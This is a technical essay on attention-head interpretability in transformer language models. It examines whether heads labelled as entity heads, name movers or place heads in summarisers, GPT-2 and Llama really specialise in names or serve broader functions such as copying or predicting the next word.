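The appendix to the June paper lists scores for all 32 cross-attention heads in each of the two models. The table below shows the three heads with the highest NEP in each model. The number after ± is the standard deviation across articles, and layer and head numbering starts at 0.

| Head | NEP | Share of attention on nouns | Most attended type of name, with its share of attention to names |
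|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, layer 1, head 7 | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | Organisations, 0.47 |
| Model 1, layer 2, head 2 | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 0.56 | Persons, 0.61 |
| Model 1, layer 2, head 0 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.44 | Persons, 0.64 |
| Model 2, layer 3, head 2 | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.42 | Persons, 0.49 |
| Model 2, layer 2, head 6 | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.43 | Persons, 0.69 |
| Model 2, layer 3, head 1 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.41 | Persons, 0.68 |

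In the follow-up, Baan and colleagues report slightly higher scores of about 0.3 for some heads, more than three times the baseline of 0.1. They don't explain why the scores rose. The cause may be a new sample of articles or better tags, since only the follow-up mentions recovering the capital letters.

The scores fit poorly with the label "location head". Baan and colleagues write that the most specialised head in model 1 corresponds to the location head from their heatmaps. The most specialised head by NEP is head 7 in layer 1, but it gives organisations 47% of its attention to names, more than any other type. Of the 64 heads in the two models, 59 attend to persons more than to any other type of name, five to organisations, and none to locations.

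The label could still be right in a weaker sense. Persons probably come first so often because they are the most common type in the articles. If locations made up, say, 15% of the name tokens but received 35% of the head's attention to names, the head would attend to them disproportionately even though organisations received more. Tagging may also affect the results, because a city's name can refer to its football club and a country's name to its government. But the appendix doesn't give the share of each type in the articles, so the heatmaps are the main evidence for the label.

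Head 2 in layer 2 has the second-highest NEP in model 1, but it also has the highest share of attention on nouns, 0.56. Even if every name token is a noun, names account for only 0.26 of that 0.56, which leaves 0.30 for common nouns like "lion".

Whether 0.30 is high depends on how common such nouns are in the articles. The three heads in model 1 whose mix of tags is closest to that of the articles, with a POS-KL of 0.03 or 0.04, give nouns 33–35% of their attention, so nouns probably make up about a third of the tokens. Names account for 10% of the tokens, which leaves about 0.23 for common nouns. By this rough estimate, head 2 in layer 2 gives common nouns about 1.3 times their baseline share and names 2.6 times theirs.

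The same subtraction for head 7 in layer 1 gives 0.38 − 0.27, or 0.11, which is about half the baseline. This head seems to favour names at the expense of common nouns. Allowing for name tokens that aren't nouns would change both estimates a little.

Although the two heads have almost the same NEP, attention to "lion" would be more surprising from head 7 in layer 1 than from head 2 in layer 2, which favours common nouns anyway, and the zoo article has few names. It would also be better evidence that head 7 attends to words for some reason other than their being names. Baan and colleagues don't say which head highlighted the lions. They also observed heads that focus on "key words", and "lion" would fit that description even though it isn't a name.

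The standard deviations suggest that some heads change their focus from article to article. Head 3 in layer 3 of model 1 has an average NEP of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Since NEP can't be negative, the scores must be very uneven. A head that scored 0.5 on four articles in ten and 0 on the rest would have almost the same figures. For such a head, ignoring the names in an article would be normal, and the average would describe almost none of its behaviour.

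### The second model

Baan and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture but different random starting values to see whether the same specialisations would appear in both. The models are almost identical in overall quality, scoring 38.76 and 38.81 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

Both models contain heads with an NEP of more than twice the baseline, so a preference for names doesn't depend on one starting point. More specific preferences vary between the models. The second model has two heads that attend to verbs more than to any other part of speech, while the first has none. One of these verb heads is head 7 in layer 1, the same position as the head with the highest NEP in the first model. Researchers therefore can't assume that a label given to a head in one trained model applies to the head in the same position in another.

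According to Baan and colleagues, the second model also has no location head. They had considered the first model's location head important for summarisation, although removing it alone made no significant difference to the summaries' scores. But the appendix gives little support for this contrast between the models, since no head in the first model attends to locations more than to every other type either.

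Baan and colleagues suggest that the models specialise differently because they have different strengths. The first model might, for example, be better at including the right locations, but the researchers didn't check whether it did better on articles where locations matter. Across 1,000 articles, the two models' ROUGE scores for the same article differed by eight points on average, although their overall scores were nearly equal. This gap shows that the models often write different summaries, but it doesn't link those differences to any particular head.

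The two models may differ in more than their starting values. The June paper describes training both, but the follow-up identifies the first as OpenNMT's ready-made model. If the researchers trained only the second, small differences in software or data preparation could also have affected which specialisations emerged.

Two models are too few to estimate how often training produces a location head, let alone one that attends to unnamed protagonists. Baan and colleagues didn't report how any head in the second model handled the zoo article. Running the article through several newly trained models would show whether attention to the lions is a regular result of training on news or a peculiarity of one model.

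## What "role" could mean, and what else names and lions share

Baan and colleagues wrote that lions play a similar role to named entities, but they didn't define "role". The word could mean at least four things, and each would lead an entity head to attend to different words. Names and lions also share simpler properties, such as being nouns, and a head that responds to one of these might attend to "lion" without tracking a role.

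### Four senses of role

One sense of "role" is reference to a particular thing. "The lion reacts in panic" is about one animal, while "lions live in groups" is about lions in general. A head that tracks reference should attend to "lion" in the first sentence but not to "lions" in the second. It would look like an entity head on most news articles, because names nearly always refer to a particular person, place or organisation. But it should also attend to "the barrel" in the zoo article, because that phrase refers to a particular barrel.

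"Role" can also mean the part a participant plays in an event. Linguists call the participant that acts the agent and the one that undergoes the action the patient. The lion is the agent when it jumps backwards and the patient when someone frees it. A head that tracks agents should therefore give "lion" more weight in the first case than in the second.

The protagonist of a news story also has a role in the sense that the text is about it. A head that tracks the topic should attend to every mention of the trapped lion, whatever the lion is doing in each sentence.

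Finally, a word can matter because the model is about to write it, which is a role in the task rather than in the article. A head that tracks upcoming output should attend to "lion" just before the summary mentions the lion, and to other words at other steps. If the model wrote a different summary of the same article, the head's attention would change.

The table applies these senses to some harder cases. "Roma" is both a football club and the Italian name for Rome. "Washington" can be a city, a government or a person. "Anna Visser" is an invented visitor whom the zoo article might have mentioned once, watching the lion.

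| Sense of role | "The lion" | "Roma" | "Washington" | "Anna Visser" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | High weight | High for both club and city | High for city, government and person | High |
| Agent in an event | High when it jumps, low when someone frees it | High for a club that wins a match, low for the city that hosts it | High for a government that imposes sanctions or a person who resigns, low for the city where this happens | Low, since she only watches |
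| Topic | High in every mention | High for whichever the article is about | High for whichever the article is about | Low |
| Upcoming output | High just before the summary mentions it | High just before the summary mentions it | High just before the summary mentions it | Low if the summary leaves her out |

A person named only once can still be important to an article, unlike the bystander Anna Visser. The article about Roma names Ciro Esposito only once, although his death is central to the story, and elsewhere refers to him with descriptions like "a young Napoli fan". A head that tracks the topic should attend to those descriptions as well as his name.

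A head that tracks the topic and a head that tracks upcoming output would both highlight "lion" if their attention were added up over a whole summary. The difference would show only at individual steps, where a topic head might attend to "lion" even while the model is writing "barrel".

### How annotators separate names from roles

Human annotators who follow the Linguistic Data Consortium's guidelines already record some of these distinctions. They label names, common nouns and pronouns, and link all the mentions of the same thing. They also label specific mentions and generic ones, like "lawyers" in "Lawyers don't work for free", and distinguish mentions that refer to a thing from mentions that only describe it, like "a lawyer" in "John is a lawyer".

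Countries, states and cities also get a role. France has an organisation role when it signs a treaty, a person role when it goes on holiday in August, and a location role when world leaders meet there. A general role covers sentences where no single aspect stands out, such as one comparing French wine with New Jersey's.

In a sentence where Beijing promises to stop selling missiles to Iran, annotators link the name to China and give it the organisation role. They would treat "Washington" the same way when it stands for the US government. In "New York defeated Boston", both names refer to teams, which annotators treat as organisations separate from the cities. By the same rule, Roma the club and Roma the city are two entities that share a name.

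These place roles record which aspect of a place the writer means, not its part in an event. In a sentence about the Soviet Union invading Afghanistan, annotators give both countries the general role, though one is the agent and the other the patient. Events need separate annotation, which the project added in 2005, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Annotation Tasks and Specifications*.

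Annotators don't mark the lion at all. An earlier set of rules, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *EDT Guidelines*, excludes all mentions of animals and most inanimate objects, and none of the seven entity types in the later guidelines covers animals. But if a text calls a man "a real turkey", annotators mark the phrase as a mention of a person. To score attention to the lion by reference or role, researchers would first have to extend the scheme to animals.

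A head that favoured organisations over locations would have to distinguish New York the team from New York the city. So even if it tracked category rather than role, it would be using information about how a name functions in its sentence.

Language models represent differences of this kind. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vectors that five models produce for mentions of the same entity cluster apart from those for other entities. On a score with a maximum of 1, Meta's Llama-2 7B rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8 for ambiguous names. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8. The model also grouped different names for the same thing, though less well when the names had little in common, like "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", two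 names for one basketball team.

This shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that any attention head uses it. Sakata and colleagues reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with a technique that picks out differences between known groups, and a head might not use the same differences. They also gave the models each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy, because a token in these models can't draw on later words. When a sentence appears only once, GPT-2's vector for "Washington" at the start can't reflect a later verb. The summariser's encoder doesn't have this limitation, because its tokens can attend in both directions.

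### Nouns, rare words and repeated words

In the zoo article, we can roughly compare "lion" with other words that share some of its properties. "Barrel" or "barrels" appears at least nine times, and the barrels are central to the story. The visitors are mentioned four times but mostly watch. The zoo's name appears once.

| A head that responds to | "Lion" | "Barrel" | "Visitors" | "Dierenrijk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
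| Nouns | High weight | High | High | High |
| Rare words | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Repeated words | Highest | High | Moderate | Low |
| Animate things | High | Low | High | Low |

A preference for nouns would explain why "lion" gets more attention than "the" or "suddenly", but not why it gets more than "barrel". It also wouldn't set an entity head apart from other heads. Baan and colleagues examined two summarisers, and in each one, 29 of the 32 cross-attention heads gave more attention to nouns than to any other part of speech. This is unsurprising because nouns are common.

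Rarity is a more serious rival explanation for entity heads in general. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained models to translate English into Russian, German or French and estimated how much each encoder head contributed to the output. In every model, one head in the first layer contributed far more than the other seven, and it attended mostly to the rarest words in a sentence.

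When the model was trained on film subtitles, this head's largest weight fell on the rarest token in 66% of sentences and on one of the two rarest in 83%. These figures exclude sentences made up entirely of the 500 most common tokens. Subtitle sentences averaged eight tokens, so a random choice would land on one of the two rarest about 25% of the time. When the model was trained on a dataset whose sentences averaged 24 tokens, the largest weight fell on one of the two rarest in more than 50% of cases, compared with about 8% by chance.

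Such a head could be mistaken for an entity head on a sentence like "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", where the rarest words are probably the names "Ekeus" and "Baghdad". But because it is in the first layer, it has no context for determining a word's role in the text.

However, rarity doesn't explain why the head highlighted "lion", which is a fairly common word. The zoo article contains rarer words, such as "perplexed" and "hysterically". A head that tracked rare words should have highlighted those, along with "Dierenrijk" if the summariser received it as a word.

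Repetition fits the lion better, since "lion" is the most frequent noun in the article. Vig and Belinkov found a head in GPT-2 that focuses on individual words in repeated phrases, often far apart. Its average attention distance, 14.2 tokens, was the longest of any head. A similar head in the summariser would have many repeated phrases to attend to in the zoo article, which tells parts of the story twice in almost the same words. But if repetition alone explained the lion, the head should also highlight "barrel", and even "hoping to beat", which appears in both versions of one sentence.

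### Animacy

Unlike the barrel, the lion is animate, meaning alive and sentient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports from its review of earlier research that people are more likely to interpret animate things as agents, and often find them easier to process when they are the subject of a sentence or mentioned first. Many grammatical systems also treat humans, animals and inanimate things differently. Animacy overlaps with one sense of role, because the lion is both animate and the agent in most of the sentences about it.

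Language models can learn about animacy from text alone, even though English mostly expresses it indirectly, through the verbs and adjectives that fit a noun. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, found that models behave much like people when a thing's animacy is typical. In stories about unusual cases, such as a peanut in love, the models came to treat the peanut as animate, sometimes after very little context, but they adapted less well than people do. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a closer match with people. Large models showed surprise at such cases at first, but significantly less once they had adapted.

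These studies examine what models do and don't identify which heads are responsible. But they suggest that a head for animacy wouldn't have to rely on a fixed list of animals and people, because information about animacy depends partly on context.

Such a head would attend to "lion" without tracking role. It would also attend to people's names, but it is less clear why it would attend to places and organisations. Perhaps it would treat them as animate when they act. This is plausible because the Linguistic Data Consortium tells annotators to treat organisations as able to act on their own, and news stories often describe a country denying something or a club winning.

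The word "visitors" is a better test, because a head that tracks animacy should attend to it about as much as to each mention of "lion", whereas a head that tracks the topic should not. Baan and colleagues mention only animals, which slightly favours the topic explanation, but four mentions of visitors would be easy to overlook among so many mentions of lions.

Animacy and repetition together would explain the reported pattern better than either does alone. The lion is animate and often mentioned, while the barrel is often mentioned but inanimate, and the visitors are animate but mentioned less often. Whether this explanation competes with the topic explanation depends partly on what counts as tracking the topic. Protagonists in the news are usually animate and often mentioned, so a head that combined these cues would find the protagonist in most stories, and it would be reasonable to say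 that it tracks the topic through them. The distinction matters when the cues fail. In a story about a craze for butter cookies, for example, a head that relied on animacy would attend to the customers, while one that tracked the topic more generally would attend to the cookies.

### The head that attends from a comma to a place name

GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next token, so one obvious explanation is that its heads attend to whatever helps with that. Vig and Belinkov concluded that the model's attention often focused on the words most relevant to the prediction. In their example, a head in the last layer attends from a comma to the preceding place name. It could be a head for place names or one for predicting the region that follows.

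In two of the three published examples, a region follows the comma ("Marietta, Georgia" and "Amman, Jordan"). In the third, a character "was born in Towson, as well as residing in" a town house. This doesn't count against the prediction account, because GPT-2 processes the comma without access to the words after it, and a state is a likely continuation of "born in Towson,".

The head's layer also matters. What an early head writes at one position can reach other positions through later heads, so an early head could collect information about places for many purposes. This head is in the last layer, with no heads after it, so what it writes at the comma can affect only the prediction of the next token.

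That doesn't establish what the head contributes to the prediction. To make "Georgia" more likely, the head would have to pass on information about Marietta that helps the model identify the state. Vig and Belinkov didn't examine the head's output or remove the head to see whether the prediction changed.

The roles in the Linguistic Data Consortium's guidelines do little to explain this head. If "Dallas, Texas" announces a plan to build a subway, annotators give Dallas the organisation role and Texas the location role. If someone is born in "Tehran, Iran", both places are locations. But when a sentence opens with "Dallas,", GPT-2 hasn't yet reached the verb that makes the city an organisation, so the head can't use that distinction. A state is a likely next word whichever role Dallas has.

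Another of Vig and Belinkov's heads is a closer parallel to the lion case. It is in the second-to-last layer and attends from an abbreviation to the part of the full phrase that helps predict the next letters. In "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)", it attends from "AM" to "Safety". In another published example, it attends to "volatile" in "volatile organic compounds (VOCs)", which isn't a name but has the same use in predicting an abbreviation. If all the examples were like the first, the head would look specialised for the names of organisations. Here, a phrase's role is its use in predicting upcoming output, which requires no notion of a protagonist.

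A third head, in the last layer, attends from the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun. In a phrase about the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany, it attends from "Germany" back to "prospects", probably because that noun helps predict the verb. A head that favoured names would more likely have attended to a name in the same phrase.

The comma head could be called a "place head", after the words it attends to, or a "region-predicting head", after what it probably does with them. The first label leaves out the comma, and the second depends on an effect that Vig and Belinkov inferred from the examples. The examples also don't show what the head does at other commas, such as the one between a person's name and age.

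## Heads in GPT-2 labelled as movers of names

Vig and Belinkov based their account of the comma head on example sentences, but researchers have labelled other heads in GPT-2 small by intervening in the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such interventions to identify three name mover heads, which copy a person's name from the prompt to the output. Later studies of these heads, and of similar heads in a larger GPT-2, suggest that they were called "name" movers more because the test prompts used names than because the heads specialise in names.

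### The indirect-object task

The prompts are sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". But a model can solve it by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains, without representing giving or receiving at all.

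Wang and colleagues built their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The average gap between the two names' logits, the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities, was 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the same model, 79.7%, perhaps because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name is more likely than every other token.

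To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a more selective form of activation patching, and applied it to each head.

1. They ran the model on a prompt and recorded the gap between the two names' logits.
2. They ran it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and saved the head's output at the last position.
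3. They ran the original prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, but only along paths that reach the prediction without passing through another head.
4. They measured how much the gap had changed.

The gap shrank sharply for head 6 in layer 9 (written 9.6), 9.9 and 10.0, which are the name mover heads. It grew sharply for 10.7 and 11.10, so these two heads normally work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads and speculate that they help the model hedge, which would limit its losses when it is wrong.

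Wang and colleagues then checked what the name movers do. From the last position, these heads give the indirect object 0.59 of their attention on average. The more attention a head gives to either name, the more its output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test the OV circuits separately, the researchers took a name's vector from early in the model, passed it through a head's OV circuit as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the name was among the top five in 98% of samples for the negative name movers, compared with 12% for an average head.

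The OV circuit would copy "John" just as well, so the choice of "Mary" must come from the QK circuit. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and write a signal that the name is a repeat. At the last position, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and write it into the vector from which the name movers compute their queries. The changed queries match both mentions of "John" less well, so most of the attention goes to "Mary".

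The information that singles out "Mary" must be in the query rather than the key at "Mary", because the vector there can't draw on the second clause, which makes her the recipient. Wang and colleagues also expect this key to hold little information specific to the task. A head can thus select a word for its role in a sentence even if nothing at that word's position records the role.

### Why the prompts could only produce labels about names

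Every candidate answer in the task is a person's name. A tagger would mark "John" and "Mary" identically, so surface category can't explain why the heads attend to one more than the other. The task therefore resembles a test of role with category held constant, but it doesn't test what the heads would do if the candidates weren't names.

The comparison prompts have the same limitation. They contain names in the same places as the original prompts, so path patching detects only effects that depend on which names appear. Wang and colleagues note an equivalent limitation in their ablations, which use a head's average output over such prompts. The average removes the identity of the name but preserves the fact that the head is outputting a name. If a head simply made names in general more likely, neither method would detect that effect.

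The test of the OV circuits also used only name tokens. A score above 95% means that the heads copy names far more reliably than an average head does, but they may copy "lion" or "blue" just as reliably.

The best evidence that these heads select names is that they give most of their attention to a name, even though the prompt also contains "store" and "drink". However, "gave a drink to" needs a recipient, and a person is a more plausible recipient than a store. In these prompts all the people have names and nothing else could plausibly receive a drink, so a head that attended to plausible recipients would produce the same pattern as one that attended to names.

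### Copying colours in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same heads in a task without names. In one of their prompts, there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the question is what colour the pencil is. A similar question and its answer come first, to establish that the next word should be a colour. GPT-2 Small does badly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with 24 layers.

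They first repeated the indirect-object experiments and found all the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described. They then applied path patching to the colour task. The two heads that contributed most to copying colours, 15.14 and 16.15, were also among those that copied names.

| Step | Indirect-object task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "John" occurs twice | "Pencil" occurs twice |
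| Use the repetition to direct attention | Inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from "John" | Content gatherer heads steer the mover heads towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Largely the same mover heads copy "blue" |

Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for the indirect-object and colour tasks and found that 25 of 32, or 78%, were common to both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head appeared only in the indirect-object task, and three content gatherer heads only in the colour task. The percentage depends on the threshold, and they say that they have no exact way to measure overlap. They also report that the heads GPT-2 small uses to compare years do essentially different things from those it uses for indirect objects, so such overlap isn't automatic.

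The content gatherer heads attend to the object in the question and to the word "color". When Merullo and colleagues stopped them from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. The same intervention on three random heads from nearby layers left accuracy at 49.9% on average. The mover heads could evidently still copy a colour, but no longer had the information about which one to copy.

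Even without this interference, accuracy is only 49.6%, and the inhibition heads seem to be part of the reason. They are active in the colour task but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. So the mechanism that steers the mover heads away from a wrong name can also steer them away from a wrong colour.

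"Name mover" is too narrow a label for 15.14 and 16.15, because they also move colour words like "blue", which a named-entity tagger wouldn't mark. The mover heads still aren't all interchangeable. Head 18.5 matters much more for names than for colours, while 15.14 is the most important mover head in the colour task. These differences could reflect some preference for one kind of word, or just differences between the prompts.

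The result also applies to GPT-2 Medium, not directly to the three heads in GPT-2 small, and heads with the same function may behave differently in the two models. According to Wang and colleagues, for example, the negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to all the names. The negative head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model answer correctly.

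### A negative name mover that suppresses copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, one of the negative heads in GPT-2 small, on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They found that the head mainly prevents the model from repeating words it has already processed.

In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers make "love" a likely next word because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely. In two other examples, the head lowers the logit of "Adobe" where the next word is "passwords" and of "cocaine" where the next word is "alcohol", so only one of the three suppressed words is a name.

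McDougall and colleagues examined both circuits across GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that the OV circuit lowers most when the head attends to that token. In the QK circuit, they used the direction that represents a predicted token as the query, and for 95.7% of tokens the best-matching key was the one for the same token. Neither figure could be so high if the head worked only on names.

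To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they compared two ablations. One replaced the head's whole direct effect on the output with an average. The other kept only copy suppression. It let the head draw on just the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and from each of these it kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. If $D_{\text{all}}$ and $D_{\text{keep}}$ are the average divergences between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after each ablation, the share explained is

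$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

which came to 76.9%. The share would be 100% if the head did nothing else and 0% if keeping copy suppression were no better than removing everything. The remaining 23.1% leaves room for other functions. McDougall and colleagues also say that they can't predict exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much.

This account explains why head 10.7 looked like a specialist in names. In the indirect-object task, the name movers make "Mary" the likely next word. Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers that word's logit, as it would for any other word the model was about to repeat.

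The head that Baan and colleagues observed is in a different kind of model and may work differently. But head 10.7 is an example of a head that attends to whichever word the model is likely to predict next, so its attention can move from names to common nouns without any change in what it does.

### Inferring a head's functions from its weights

Researchers can also avoid the problem of choosing prompts by examining the weights directly. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) did this with a method called MAPS. It turns a head's OV circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

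$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Here $E$ contains one vector per token, $W_{VO}$ is the OV circuit, and $U$ converts vectors into logits. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ measures how much the head raises the logit of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$.

Elhelo and Geva then tested the table against 20 relations, each a list of token pairs. For "country to capital", one pair is France and Paris. For name copying, both members of a pair are the same name. The head's score for a relation $R$ is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's row:

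$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbb{1}\left[t\in \text{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

where $D_R$ is the list of pairs and $m_s$ is the row for token $s$. For the copying relations in GPT-2, $k$ is 1, so the name itself has to come first. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. The list for GPT-2 contains 132 names, so a head needs to copy about 20 of them to qualify.

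All three name movers in GPT-2 small qualified as name copiers, and both negative name movers qualified for the suppression version of the relation. Elhelo and Geva also found 21 other name-copying heads. Wang and colleagues had identified six of these as backups that take over after an ablation, but hadn't classed any of the 21 as name movers. With the three name movers, that makes 24 of the model's 144 heads. Most of the 24 evidently contribute little to the indirect-object task, so the ability to copy a name doesn't by itself explain why the three name movers matter there; they must also attend to the right place.

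Each of the five name movers, positive and negative, also implements many other relations. The relations Elhelo and Geva tested include linking a country to its capital, a word to its first letter and an adjective to its comparative. A head's weights may support several functions, of which a given task uses only one, so a head correctly labelled a name copier may have other functions too.

The classification describes what a head would write if it attended to a particular word. It doesn't cover the QK circuit, so it can't show whether the head attends to names more than to other words. Context can also change a head's output. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, name-copying scores computed from the weights had a correlation of 0.97 with scores from actual runs when each head could attend only to the name itself, but 0.70 when it could also attend to the words before it.

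### Dividing a head into directions

A more detailed method looks inside the QK circuits of the name movers. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided each circuit with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ then becomes

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_{n=1}^{64}\sigma_n\,(\tilde{x}_i\cdot u_n)(\tilde{x}_j\cdot v_n)$$

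where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the vector at position $i$ with an extra 1 to account for constant terms, $u_n$ and $v_n$ are directions in that space, and $\sigma_n$ is the strength of part $n$. Ahmad and colleagues number the parts from strongest to weakest and call them singular directions. Each one adds to or subtracts from the match, so a word can score highly on one direction and still receive little attention overall.

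They trained a mask that gives every direction in the model a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushes the weights towards 0. On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the directions reproduced the full model's answers 77% of the time. They then looked for patterns in the three name movers' directions.

| Head | Direction | Reading proposed by Ahmad and colleagues | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
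| 9.6 | 7 | Separates entities from actions | Average of +3.52 for entities, −4.44 for actions |
| 9.6 | 28 | Entity salience | 4.05 to 5.68 for first mentions of names, 0.50 for "the" |
| 9.9 | 16 | Inhibits attention to repeated names | Second mentions score 2.31 lower than first mentions on average |
| 9.9 | 51 | Prioritises entities | Favours people's names, especially early ones |
| 10.0 | 6 | Semantic filter | High for names and places such as "zoo", low for verbs and function words |
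| 10.0 | 20 | Favours indirect objects | Higher for the indirect object in 54–59% of cases |

Direction 7 in head 9.6 clearly separates names from verbs in the reported examples. "Jerry" and "Mary" score +2.87 and +2.78 in one sentence, while "went" and "gave" score −4.33 and −4.17. These examples don't compare names with common nouns. Ahmad and colleagues describe the direction as favouring objects as well as people, so it looks more like a preference for nouns or things in general. If so, "lion" might score much like a name. Direction 6 in head 10.0 may reflect the same general preference, because "zoo" is among its highest-scoring words.

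The label "entity salience" for direction 28 in head 9.6 has weaker support. The conjunction "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, whereas the second mention of "Kevin" scores 2.07, barely more than "to" at 1.93. If salience meant importance to the text, a second mention of a participant should score well above a conjunction. A preference for names at their first appearance fits the scores better, but it doesn't explain the score for "and" either.

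Direction 20 in head 10.0 comes closest to tracking a grammatical role, but it favours the right name only slightly more often than chance. In the task, the indirect object is also the name that occurs once, so a small preference for unrepeated names would produce the same result.

The mask provides some evidence that these directions matter together. It gives direction 28 in head 9.6 a weight of 0.97 and direction 7 a weight of 0.64. But a high weight doesn't establish what a direction does. Ahmad and colleagues intervened on individual types of direction only in a different task, where they switched the model's prediction between "he" and "she" by changing OV directions linked to gender. They acknowledge that they haven't fully established each direction's causal role. For the name movers, the proposed functions therefore remain interpretations of scores on one kind of prompt.

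### From copying names to preferring them

In the indirect-object prompts, any head that copied the right answer had to copy a name. The colour task supports the broader description of these heads as copying words in general, at least in GPT-2 Medium, because largely the same heads copy words that aren't named entities. Which word they copy depends on the rest of the prompt. They attend less to "John" when the name appears a second time, and more to "blue" when the question is about a pencil. Being a name is therefore not enough for a word to be copied, and in GPT-2 Medium it isn't necessary either.

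That still doesn't mean that the heads track protagonists. Mary is a recipient and "blue" is a property of a pencil, so they share no role in the events or scenes that the prompts describe. But each is the right next word, so upcoming output is the sense of role that fits best.

The label "entity head" could have a similar origin, since news articles, like the indirect-object prompts, contain many names. But Wang and colleagues selected the name movers for their effect on a prediction at a single position, whereas Baan and colleagues selected entity heads for their average attention over a whole summary. A head can meet one criterion without meeting the other, so evidence that the name movers copy other words doesn't refute the claim that a different head prefers names.

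Such heads may exist even in GPT-2. In Vig and Belinkov's study, the five heads that attended most to proper nouns were in the model's last three layers. The name movers are in those layers too, so some of the five could be name movers or their neighbours. Elhelo and Geva found that more heads qualified for copying names than for copying ordinary words in each of the six models they examined, which also suggests that copying names is partly separate from copying in general.

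| Model | Heads that copy names | Heads that copy ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 35 |
| Phi-2 | 25 | 15 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 11 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 1 |

At least 36 heads in GPT-2 XL, and at least 13 in Llama-3.1 70B, thus passed the test for names but not the one for ordinary words. Part of the difference could come from the test, because names may have fewer variants in the vocabulary than common words do. A word like "water" has several entries, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. A head that attended to "water" and raised "Water" most would fail the strict version of the test that Elhelo and Geva used for GPT-2, even though it had copied the word and changed only the capital letter.

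Elhelo and Geva also removed the 150 heads in Pythia 12B with the highest scores for copying names. Accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads had no effect. On two control tasks, accuracy stayed at about 90%. Control tasks had to share fewer than 15% of the removed heads, which may have excluded the copying of ordinary words. The result therefore confirms that these heads matter for copying names, but does not show how many of them matter only for that.

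This kind of specialisation would lie in the OV circuit, where NEP can't detect it. A head could spread its attention evenly over an article and still copy only the names.

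## Heads that select relevant content in recent models

A name mover head in GPT-2 attends to whichever name is the right answer. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports similar heads in Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. These "filter heads" attend to the items in a list that satisfy a condition, whether or not the items are names.

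### How researchers found the filter heads

A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then asks for the fruit. At the last token, just before the model answers, a filter head puts most of its attention on "Peach". To test whether the head's query causes this, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the model three times.

1. They ran it on a prompt that asks for a fruit and saved the head's query at the last position.
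2. They ran it on a prompt that asks for a vehicle in a different list, which also contains a fruit. The head attended to the vehicle.
3. They ran the second prompt again with the saved query in place of the head's own. The head now attended to the fruit.

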